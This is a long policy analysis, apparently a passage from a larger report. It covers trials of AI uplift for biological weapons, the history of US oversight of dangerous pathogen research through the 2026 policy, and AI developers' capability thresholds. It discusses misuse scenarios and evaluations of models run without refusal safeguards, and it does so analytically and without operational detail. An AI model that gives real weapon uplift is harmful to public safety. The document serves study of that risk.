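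An earlier trial makes these averages look less reliable. Ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. This may not mean the older model helped more, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups over only three, and a few weak participants can shift the average in groups this small.

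By June 2026, Anthropic was testing teams as well as individuals. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes five teams that tried to plan a biological catastrophe. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists using the model did significantly better than three using only the internet.

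Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that work of this quality would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much of this was uplift. The saving in time is the graders' estimate and not a measurement. With only six teams, the ranking is weak evidence too. If all six had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places one time in five:

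$$\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Even equal performance would be remarkable, because specialists would normally have a clear advantage in their own subject. Anthropic counted the exercise among its strongest evidence that the model could stand in for rare experts on some tasks. But it gave short tests less weight than their scores might suggest, because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

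In the card for a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached a similar overall judgement. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The largest hands-on trial found no significant effect from LLM assistance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had no more than ten participants.

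The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 people could use only the internet. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

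The main measure was success at all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The absolute uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

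On other measures, people with models tended to do better, including on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, a basic laboratory skill, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of people with models completed the step.

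Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. They planned this calculation after the trial, when they already knew that completion rates were low, so it carries less weight than the main measure would have with more successes.

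Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Why the results conflict

Novices with models did much better on computer-based tasks but no better at laboratory work. The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or practical skill. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, says this includes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require, and comes from hands-on mentorship. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares biology tests with a driver's manual, which people can memorise without being able to drive.

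Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Researchers use AI a great deal, but it helps them less in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall covers in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Revill and Jefferson, writing about tacit knowledge and biological weapons, argue that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of this barrier. The popularity of YouTube in the Active Site trial fits their argument, since a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe in text. But both groups could watch the videos, so what people learned from them doesn't count as uplift from the models.

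Lack of practical skill also can't explain the whole null result, because the models often gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task, in which people had to select the right materials and then work with them. Selecting the materials needed no practical skill.

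Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, though many of them had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. This put the success rate among people with the right materials at 21%, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

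The success rate among people who requested materials therefore splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{29}{60}}_{\text{right plan}} \times \underbrace{\frac{12}{29}}_{\text{carried it out}} = \frac{12}{60}$$

About 48% of the 60 people had the right plan, and about 41% of those succeeded at the bench, which gives an overall success rate of 20%. If a better model had given everyone the right plan, and they had all been equally skilled at the bench, about 41% would have succeeded. That is double the actual rate, but the other 59% would still have failed at the bench. Even 41% may be too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at bench work.

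Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants and handle badly written questions better, so trial results go out of date quickly. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic had already tested a newer model on biologists. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the trial ended.

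Users also differ in how they use models. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the novices with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and that people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells. Some of Anthropic's later teams included someone skilled at getting good answers out of a model.

Small samples make all these differences harder to interpret. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

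$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Even a threefold uplift is very hard to detect when almost everyone fails. Detecting the invented rise from 1% to 3% would take about 760 people in each group, ten times as many as in the Active Site trial.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were much lower, and the researchers calculated that at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

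### Whether a null result reassures

The Active Site trial is reassuring about one scenario, in which a novice uses a 2025 model to become competent in a laboratory quickly. After eight weeks with a fully equipped laboratory and no safety classifiers, about 95% of the people with models had failed to complete the central tasks. They didn't have to find premises or buy materials, as they would in a real attempt. Hong and colleagues argue that their upper limit of about 2.6 for a typical task gives policymakers a measurement where they had mostly relied on theory.

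That upper limit is high enough that the trial can't rule out the relative uplift experts had predicted. Before the results came out, biologists and people with a strong record in forecasting expected 12% of novices to succeed without models and 27% with them. Both figures were too high, but the relative uplift they imply, 27/12 or 2.25, lies inside the trial's range.

Small gains on single tasks might also add up over a long project. Suppose a project has three independent stages, and a model raises the chance of success at each from 20% to 30%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 0.8% to 2.7%, more than threefold. If the model helps with only one stage, the chance rises only to 1.2%. Participants in the Active Site trial worked on separate tasks rather than one combined project, so the trial can't show which case is more realistic.

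Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a catastrophe would need only one group to succeed. In Anthropic's trial of written protocols, those written with the newer Mythos Preview were better on average than those written with Opus 4.6, but the best protocol written with each model had two critical failures. A different model could improve the best protocol without improving the average, and a trial that reported only averages would not show it.

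The people who try to misuse models may not be novices. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which its models might have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of significant dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern", not as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. A trial of students new to the laboratory is a poor guide to uplift for people like these.

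Many security experts nonetheless worry about beginners. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The respondents saw the help AI gives to less skilled people and states as the main threat. The survey records informed opinion, which can be very wrong, as the forecasts for the Active Site trial were.

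Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and Active Site wants such trials repeated regularly. Running the same trial with 2026 models would test whether bad advice or a lack of practical skill mostly held the novices back. The group with models should now do clearly better than the other group if the main problem was bad advice, but the two should stay close if it was a lack of practical skill.

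## Reviewing dangerous biological research before it is done

An uplift trial needs a finished model to test. Biology funders usually step in earlier, while an experiment is still a proposal and they can ask for changes or refuse to pay. The United States has worked this way for about fifty years and has rewritten its rules several times, each time having to decide which projects need review and who should review them. Most of the rules bind only people and institutions that take federal money, because the main penalty is losing that money.

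### From accidents to misuse

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match containment to the estimated danger, with ordinary precautions for low-risk experiments and sealed facilities for high-risk ones, and to postpone a few experiments.

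The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA work must have a local biosafety committee review that work. NIH loosened the rules within a few years, as experience suggested most experiments were safer than people had feared, but the basic arrangement has lasted. NIH did not propose a replacement until August 2026. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research.

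The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. Biosafety committees therefore asked whether a microbe might escape, but had no duty to ask whether somebody might copy the experiment on purpose. In 2001 researchers created a strain of mousepox that could overcome vaccines. This raised the fear that terrorists might alter smallpox in a similar way, according to a source cited in *High Risk Research* (2026), a review of such research by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

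In 2004 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee found that US rules covered laboratory safety and access to the most dangerous pathogens, but that nobody had the job of checking an experiment for possible misuse before it began. It wanted biosafety committees to do this for seven kinds of "experiments of concern" and to refer hard cases to a national body. The report had no legal force, but the government adopted one of its proposals that year by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

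### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government began requiring reviews for misuse in March 2012, during a dispute over two papers on bird flu. The new policy covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results somebody could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Funding agencies had to search their own projects for it. A project qualified only if it used one of 15 listed agents, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and was likely to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. If $L$ is the list of agents and $E$ the list of effects, a project that used agent $a$ to produce effect $e$ was a candidate only when

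$$a \in L \quad \text{and} \quad e \in E$$

The first condition requires almost no judgement, since a laboratory knows whether it works with Ebola virus. It also excludes most biological research. An official told the Associated Press in *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) that the government had checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents. Only a handful met the criteria for special attention, according to the Washington Examiner's copy of the story.

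In September 2014 the government gave part of the work to universities and other institutions. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, federally funded scientists who worked with the 15 agents had to alert their institution to possible dual-use concerns. The institution then had to evaluate the project and tell the government whether it shared those concerns, or risk losing federal money. A White House official explained that scientists know their own research best, and that new concerns can arise after the government has finished its review.

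The same Associated Press story pointed out that the list had a weakness, since it omitted SARS and MERS, two coronavirus diseases that had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002. Rebecca Moritz, who worked on the rules at a university, guessed that the government would eventually expand the list, and said her campus was already considering dual use more broadly.

It is hard to say how well these reviews worked. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 their agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. Agencies reported to the White House on the risks they found and the measures they took, but did not publish these reports, so nobody outside government can tell how often a review changed an experiment. In January 2026, GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, publish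 the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

About three weeks after extending the DURC rules to institutions, the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread, so that it could review the risks. SARS and MERS were not on the DURC list. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them.

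During the pause, NSABB studied which gain-of-function research needed more oversight. In 2016 it concluded that only a small subset did, namely work that could produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic by spreading easily among people and making them very ill. NIH also commissioned an independent study of the risks and benefits.

The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning potential pandemic pathogens that somebody had made more transmissible or more harmful. A proposal needed review if researchers could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use one, whether or not the pathogen was on a list of agents. NIH had to identify such proposals before funding them and refer them to a department-level group, which weighed the risks and benefits and examined the researchers' safety plans.

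By July 2025 the group had reviewed four projects. Researchers changed three or removed parts to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. GAO reports that for two of the projects, the group recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and concluded that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same scientific question.

Four projects in more than seven years is a small number, possibly because NIH overlooked some that the group should have reviewed. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms so that reviewers would identify these proposals consistently, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. The rule may also have deterred risky work before proposals reached the department. A committee at NIH's infectious disease institute could tell researchers that their project needed departmental review and let them drop the risky part or submit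 a new proposal instead, and those cases would not be counted among the four.

The same problem affects counts of refusals elsewhere in HHS. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that the agency had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks, and that its committees withhold approval until researchers have dealt with every concern. A low number of refusals could therefore come from lenient reviewers or from strict reviewers whom researchers eventually satisfy. Telling which would require comparing proposals before and after review, and that evidence is missing.

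GAO also recommended that HHS publish more about who sat on the departmental group and how the group applied its criteria. This recommendation and an older one were still open in December 2025. Under the older one, a single federal body would assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories across the country, including privately funded work.

### A policy that never got a trial

The government tried to combine these separate schemes in May 2024. The new policy replaced the short list with broad categories that could include more pathogens, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024), a digest from a society of pathologists. The policy covered threats to crops and livestock as well as people, and described in more detail which experiments would draw attention. Scientists had resisted an earlier draft, and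 the final rules were narrower, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

The 2024 policy gave the government no direct control over privately funded research, but an institution that took any federal money for life science was supposed to apply similar oversight to its privately funded scientists (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024). Work on extinct pathogens, which researchers can now recreate from their genomes, would get the closest scrutiny.

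Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that the order superseded the agency's version of the policy. We therefore have no record from which to judge whether the policy's broad categories would have worked better than the list.

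In June 2025 NIH began terminating or suspending projects under the order, including some on tuberculosis. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) gives the agency's definition, which covered research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". Unlike the 2017 framework, it did not require the pathogen to be capable of causing a pandemic. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts thought the order's wording was so broad that it could stop useful, low-risk studies.

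The White House missed its deadline for the replacement policy in September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told the magazine Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason. Projects remained on hold for more than a year while researchers waited for a policy on which work could continue.

### Seven outcomes in the 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came in July 2026. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes. It also bars funding for research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern. For research in other foreign countries, funders must check that local oversight is adequate.

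Most of the seven outcomes go back to the Fink report:

| Experiments of concern in the Fink report | Outcomes in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Showing how to make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine |
| Giving resistance to useful antibiotics or antivirals | Giving resistance to useful treatments or preventive measures, or helping the agent evade detection |
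| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Making the agent's effects more harmful |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate |
| Changing which hosts a pathogen can infect | Changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect |
| Helping a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection | Included with resistance above |
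| Enabling somebody to turn an agent into a weapon | No separate outcome |
| No counterpart | Making people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No counterpart | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of research. The 2012 DURC policy already included almost the same seven effects but applied them to only 15 agents. The 2026 policy applies them to any organism, toxin or infectious material that can harm living things, supplies such as food and water, or natural resources.

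The policy replaces the list with a test of severity. An experiment counts only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial damage to something like public health, farming, the economy or national security. The damage may come from an information hazard, so a published method could count even if no microbe left the laboratory.

The likelihood of an outcome determines what happens to a proposal that passes this test. Let $p$ be the chance that the work produces one of the seven outcomes. The policy in effect sets two thresholds, $t_1$ and $t_2$:

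$$\begin{cases} p < t_1 & \text{no special federal review} \\ t_1 \le p < t_2 & \text{funding possible after federal review} \\ p \ge t_2 & \text{no federal funding} \end{cases}$$

The ban covers work that deliberately seeks an outcome, whatever its chance of success. The middle category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, lies between two thresholds. As a rough guide, research meets the lower threshold if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", rather than consider it possible but highly unlikely. The upper threshold is a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define.

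### One proposal under the new rules

Suppose a plant scientist wants to know how quickly a fungus that is killing maize could become resistant to a new fungicide, and plans to grow it with small doses of the chemical to see what survives. Resistance to an agriculturally useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes, and a resistant strain could ruin harvests if it escaped. But the DURC rules of 2012 and 2014 would not have applied, because the fungus was never on the list of 15 agents.

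The scientist must first decide whether the proposal meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If the proposal might meet one, the scientist and an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest, first analyze its risks and benefits. A designated official at the institution also certifies that the application is accurate.

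If a federal agency is considering funding the work, the scientist and the committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include changes that ensure the experiment will not become dangerous gain-of-function research. The scientist might use a strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory, or look for resistance that already exists in fields.

The agency sends these documents to a single third-party review body for the whole government. The body is independent of the researcher and the institution, but federal agencies set it up, and its members are officials and experts in fields ranging from molecular biology to ethics and law enforcement. It should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, but the funding agency makes the final decision. Work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security can have an expedited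 review, which should take no more than 30 days.

If the project goes ahead, the institutional committee checks it at least once a year. A scientist who finds that the work may have crossed into the prohibited category must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The rule exists because nobody can foresee every result. For example, the fungus might become resistant to several fungicides even though the scientist was studying only one.

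### Audits and penalties

The process depends on the scientist's first answer. If the scientist attests that the fungus project raises no concern, the institution and the funding agency may still notice a problem, but the review body will not normally see the proposal. The policy therefore lets the body randomly audit up to 25% of these attestations each year.

The chance of catching someone depends on how many attestations the body audits and how good the audits are. If it audits a share $a$ and an audit spots a false attestation with probability $c$, the chance of catching somebody at least once in $k$ false attestations is

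$$1 - (1 - ac)^k$$

provided the audits are independent. Suppose an audit spots the problem half the time. At the full 25%, one false attestation has a 12.5% chance of discovery, and five have about a 49% chance. But 25% is a maximum, and the policy sets no minimum, so the body could legally audit far fewer or none.

Audits may be more useful for finding honest mistakes. If many scientists overlook the same outcome, even a small random sample should show it, and agencies could then correct their guidance. Under the earlier rules, no outside body routinely checked the projects that researchers considered harmless.

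A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years. These penalties can apply whether they lie deliberately or fail to recognise and report unexpected dangerous research. An employer may also be responsible for a violation by one of its researchers, which gives universities a strong reason to check attestations carefully.

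Grants and contracts must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A false attestation could therefore lead to a lawsuit as well as the loss of a grant.

### Research outside the ban

Funding conditions have little effect on people who don't need the funding. A company that takes no federal money can pay for its own gain-of-function research without breaking the policy. The policy encourages such companies to adopt similar oversight and states that failing to do so may affect their chances of future federal funding. It also states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take a new law.

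Institutions that do take federal life science money must check all their life science research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report any privately funded work of concern to their main federal funder every year. The policy does not prohibit that private work, so the government may learn about a dangerous project but have no power under the policy to stop it.

Purely computational research is also largely exempt. A scientist may develop a biological model or use software to design a new form of an agent without breaking the policy, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. If a federally funded proposal includes making the design in a laboratory and the work meets either definition, the ordinary rules apply. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI, but the policy gives this group no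 power to review or stop computational work.

The exemption fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy, which accepts that information alone can cause serious harm. If a federally funded scientist worked out at the bench how to make a crop fungus more destructive, the work could count as dangerous gain-of-function research. But the policy would not prohibit a model from giving the same method in answer to a question, and someone without federal funding could then try it. The boundary has a practical advantage, because a committee can review a proposed experiment but not every calculation that might contribute to one.

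### The government's case and the objections

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research in the Wall Street Journal. He argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they report those risks, principles quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls the policy the first explicit government-wide ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

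The case for a ban depends on weighing a small chance of a pandemic against disputed benefits. GAO found broad agreement in the literature that this research carries risks of accidents and misuse, but no agreement on how far it had directly led to vaccines or treatments. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. If the practical benefit is small, even a very low risk of a global outbreak could justify a ban.

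There is little direct evidence about the size of that risk. None of GAO's sources identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. One of the eight experts was convinced that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible but found other explanations plausible too. The absence of a confirmed disaster is weak evidence of safety, because an event with a 1% chance each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in a decade.

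ASM, a society of microbiologists, criticised the ban, saying the policy's broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding other countries to high US standards, but that within the United States he wanted investment in safe facilities and training instead of prohibitions (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar warnings that restricting carefully regulated work could weaken preparedness.

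The policy partly addresses this objection. It does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons, and reviewers are to weigh a project's contribution to countermeasures against the possible harm. But basic research often comes years before anybody knows which product it will help. A scientist studying how a virus might change could struggle to show that the work qualifies for this protection.

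A ban has little downside if safer methods can answer the same questions. The departmental group that reviewed four projects under the 2017 framework found no feasible, safer alternative for two of them. This supports the critics' claim that some knowledge would be lost, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was worth the risk.

Even some supporters of stricter rules fear that the new US policy's vague language could make it less clear what the government will fund, according to Sara Reardon's report in Science, extracted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for more control over this research and gave the 2025 order cautious support, told Reardon that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert,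 said she thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

The text is unclear about the purpose of a risk mitigation plan. Potential dangerous gain-of-function research may receive funding after review, but the text defines the plan as not being a way to allow such research. A reader could conclude that scientists may do the work once they have a plan, or that they must use the plan to change the work until it no longer belongs in this category.

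Tuberculosis research shows why the wording matters. Scientists testing a new drug may deliberately grow resistant bacteria to learn how resistance develops and how long the drug is likely to stay useful. This produces one of the seven outcomes almost by design. Eligibility for federal funding then depends on whether the bacteria could cause "significant" consequences, and two reasonable committees could disagree. One might say no because resistant tuberculosis already arises in patients, while the other might say yes because the new drug may be the last one that works.

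Agency guidance could settle some of these cases. Counting from the policy's date of 20 July 2026, agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Departments have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own implementation guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end only once both the guidance and the review arrangements exist. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged projects as paused. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether agencies had met the October and November deadlines.

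### Lists against outcomes

A scientist can check a list in seconds to see whether a rule applies, but the list covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Officials can add to it, though often only after a new threat has appeared. For example, in November 2021, well into the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS added certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to a separate list, the one used to control who may hold dangerous pathogens. A list can also cover harmless work, since a routine study of a listed microbe has to go through at least a first check.

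An outcome rule can cover an organism that nobody has yet discovered or made. For example, the 2026 policy's first outcome covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. But an outcome rule also requires scientists to predict the results of experiments they are doing because they don't know the results.

Their mistakes matter more when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose agencies consider 10,000 proposals, ten of which are truly dangerous. An outcome rule might catch all ten and wrongly flag only 5% of the others. Reviewers would then receive about 510 proposals, and only 2% of these would be dangerous:

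$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990} \approx 0.02$$

With a list, reviewers might receive 200 proposals, including six of the ten dangerous projects. The outcome rule would find the other four but require about 310 more reviews. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real error rates of either kind of rule. The extra reviews could be worthwhile if one of the additional projects might start a pandemic, but the reviewers would need far more capacity than the departmental group that handled four projects in seven years.

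The penalties also affect what scientists report. Someone who wrongly flags a harmless project faces paperwork and perhaps a 90-day review, while someone who wrongly clears a dangerous one could lose five years of funding. A cautious scientist will therefore flag doubtful projects or avoid the subject, and counts of reviews will not include the projects avoided. A scientist who badly needs the grant will be tempted to clear a doubtful project, because a negative attestation avoids the delay and most such attestations will not be audited.

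Published decisions could reduce the guesswork without bringing back a fixed list. If the review body explained why it allowed one study of drug resistance and rejected another, scientists could compare their own plans with both, and the set of examples would grow as new kinds of experiment appeared. The policy requires the body to publish an annual report on its recommendations, omitting details that might endanger national security or the safety of the research. The body can therefore publish least about the most dangerous proposals, which would be the most useful examples.

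## Setting danger thresholds and reviewers for AI models

A biology funder can refuse an experiment before anyone carries it out. An AI developer faces the comparable decision after it has trained a model and wants to release it. By then it can test the model itself, but it has already paid for the training and often has rivals close behind.

Leading developers have published policies that state in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. The level of ability that triggers the requirement is called a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other promises that many of these policies share, such as halting development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready, and testing models thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating their abilities.

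### From a threat scenario to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a policy works. It starts with a threat scenario, such as someone with basic technical training using a model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, go beyond what people could do with tools that already existed, such as those available in 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

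OpenAI then defines the threshold as the abilities a model would need to make the scenario realistic. Biology and chemistry have two thresholds, called High and Critical.

Before each major model release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. The biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the results are unclear, the company can commission slower studies, such as expert testing or laboratory trials.

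The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the group decides that a model has reached the High threshold, the group needs a second report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, and evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI might argue that users can't get dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

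The advisory group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release. For Critical, the framework says OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### The biological thresholds compared

Anthropic and OpenAI both have one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. The notes in *CB Threat Models* give Anthropic's definition of the first threshold, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarises Anthropic's definition of the second.

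| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons of catastrophic potential, and to deploy them | The model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |

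The definitions for known weapons are similar but could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Anthropic's covers deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining it, while OpenAI's covers only creating the threat. A model that helped people make a pathogen but not spread it might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. "Counterfactual" means help that the person could not otherwise have had, so whether a model crosses OpenAI's threshold also depends on the 2021 baseline. Neither company says how large an increase in the success rate counts as "significant" or "meaningful".

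Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the biological level if its help to people with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends partly on the number of attackers, so an evaluator also needs an estimate of that number, which testing the model cannot provide.

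### When a developer can't rule the danger out

Some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a danger threshold, but a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, acknowledges this.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its model has crossed a threshold. A model that has crossed it would reach the pass mark 95% of the time, but a harmless model with good textbook knowledge would also reach it 60% of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous is then

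$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.60} \approx 61\% \text{ after a high score,} \qquad \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.40} \approx 11\% \text{ after a low one.}$$

A low score on the easy tests is quite reassuring, but a high score leaves the developer almost as unsure as before. As models improve, more of them get high scores, so developers have to rely on slow trials with human participants.

Developers can also add safeguards before they know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes the safeguards as a precaution. They made the model's parameters harder to steal and limited its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI says it has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

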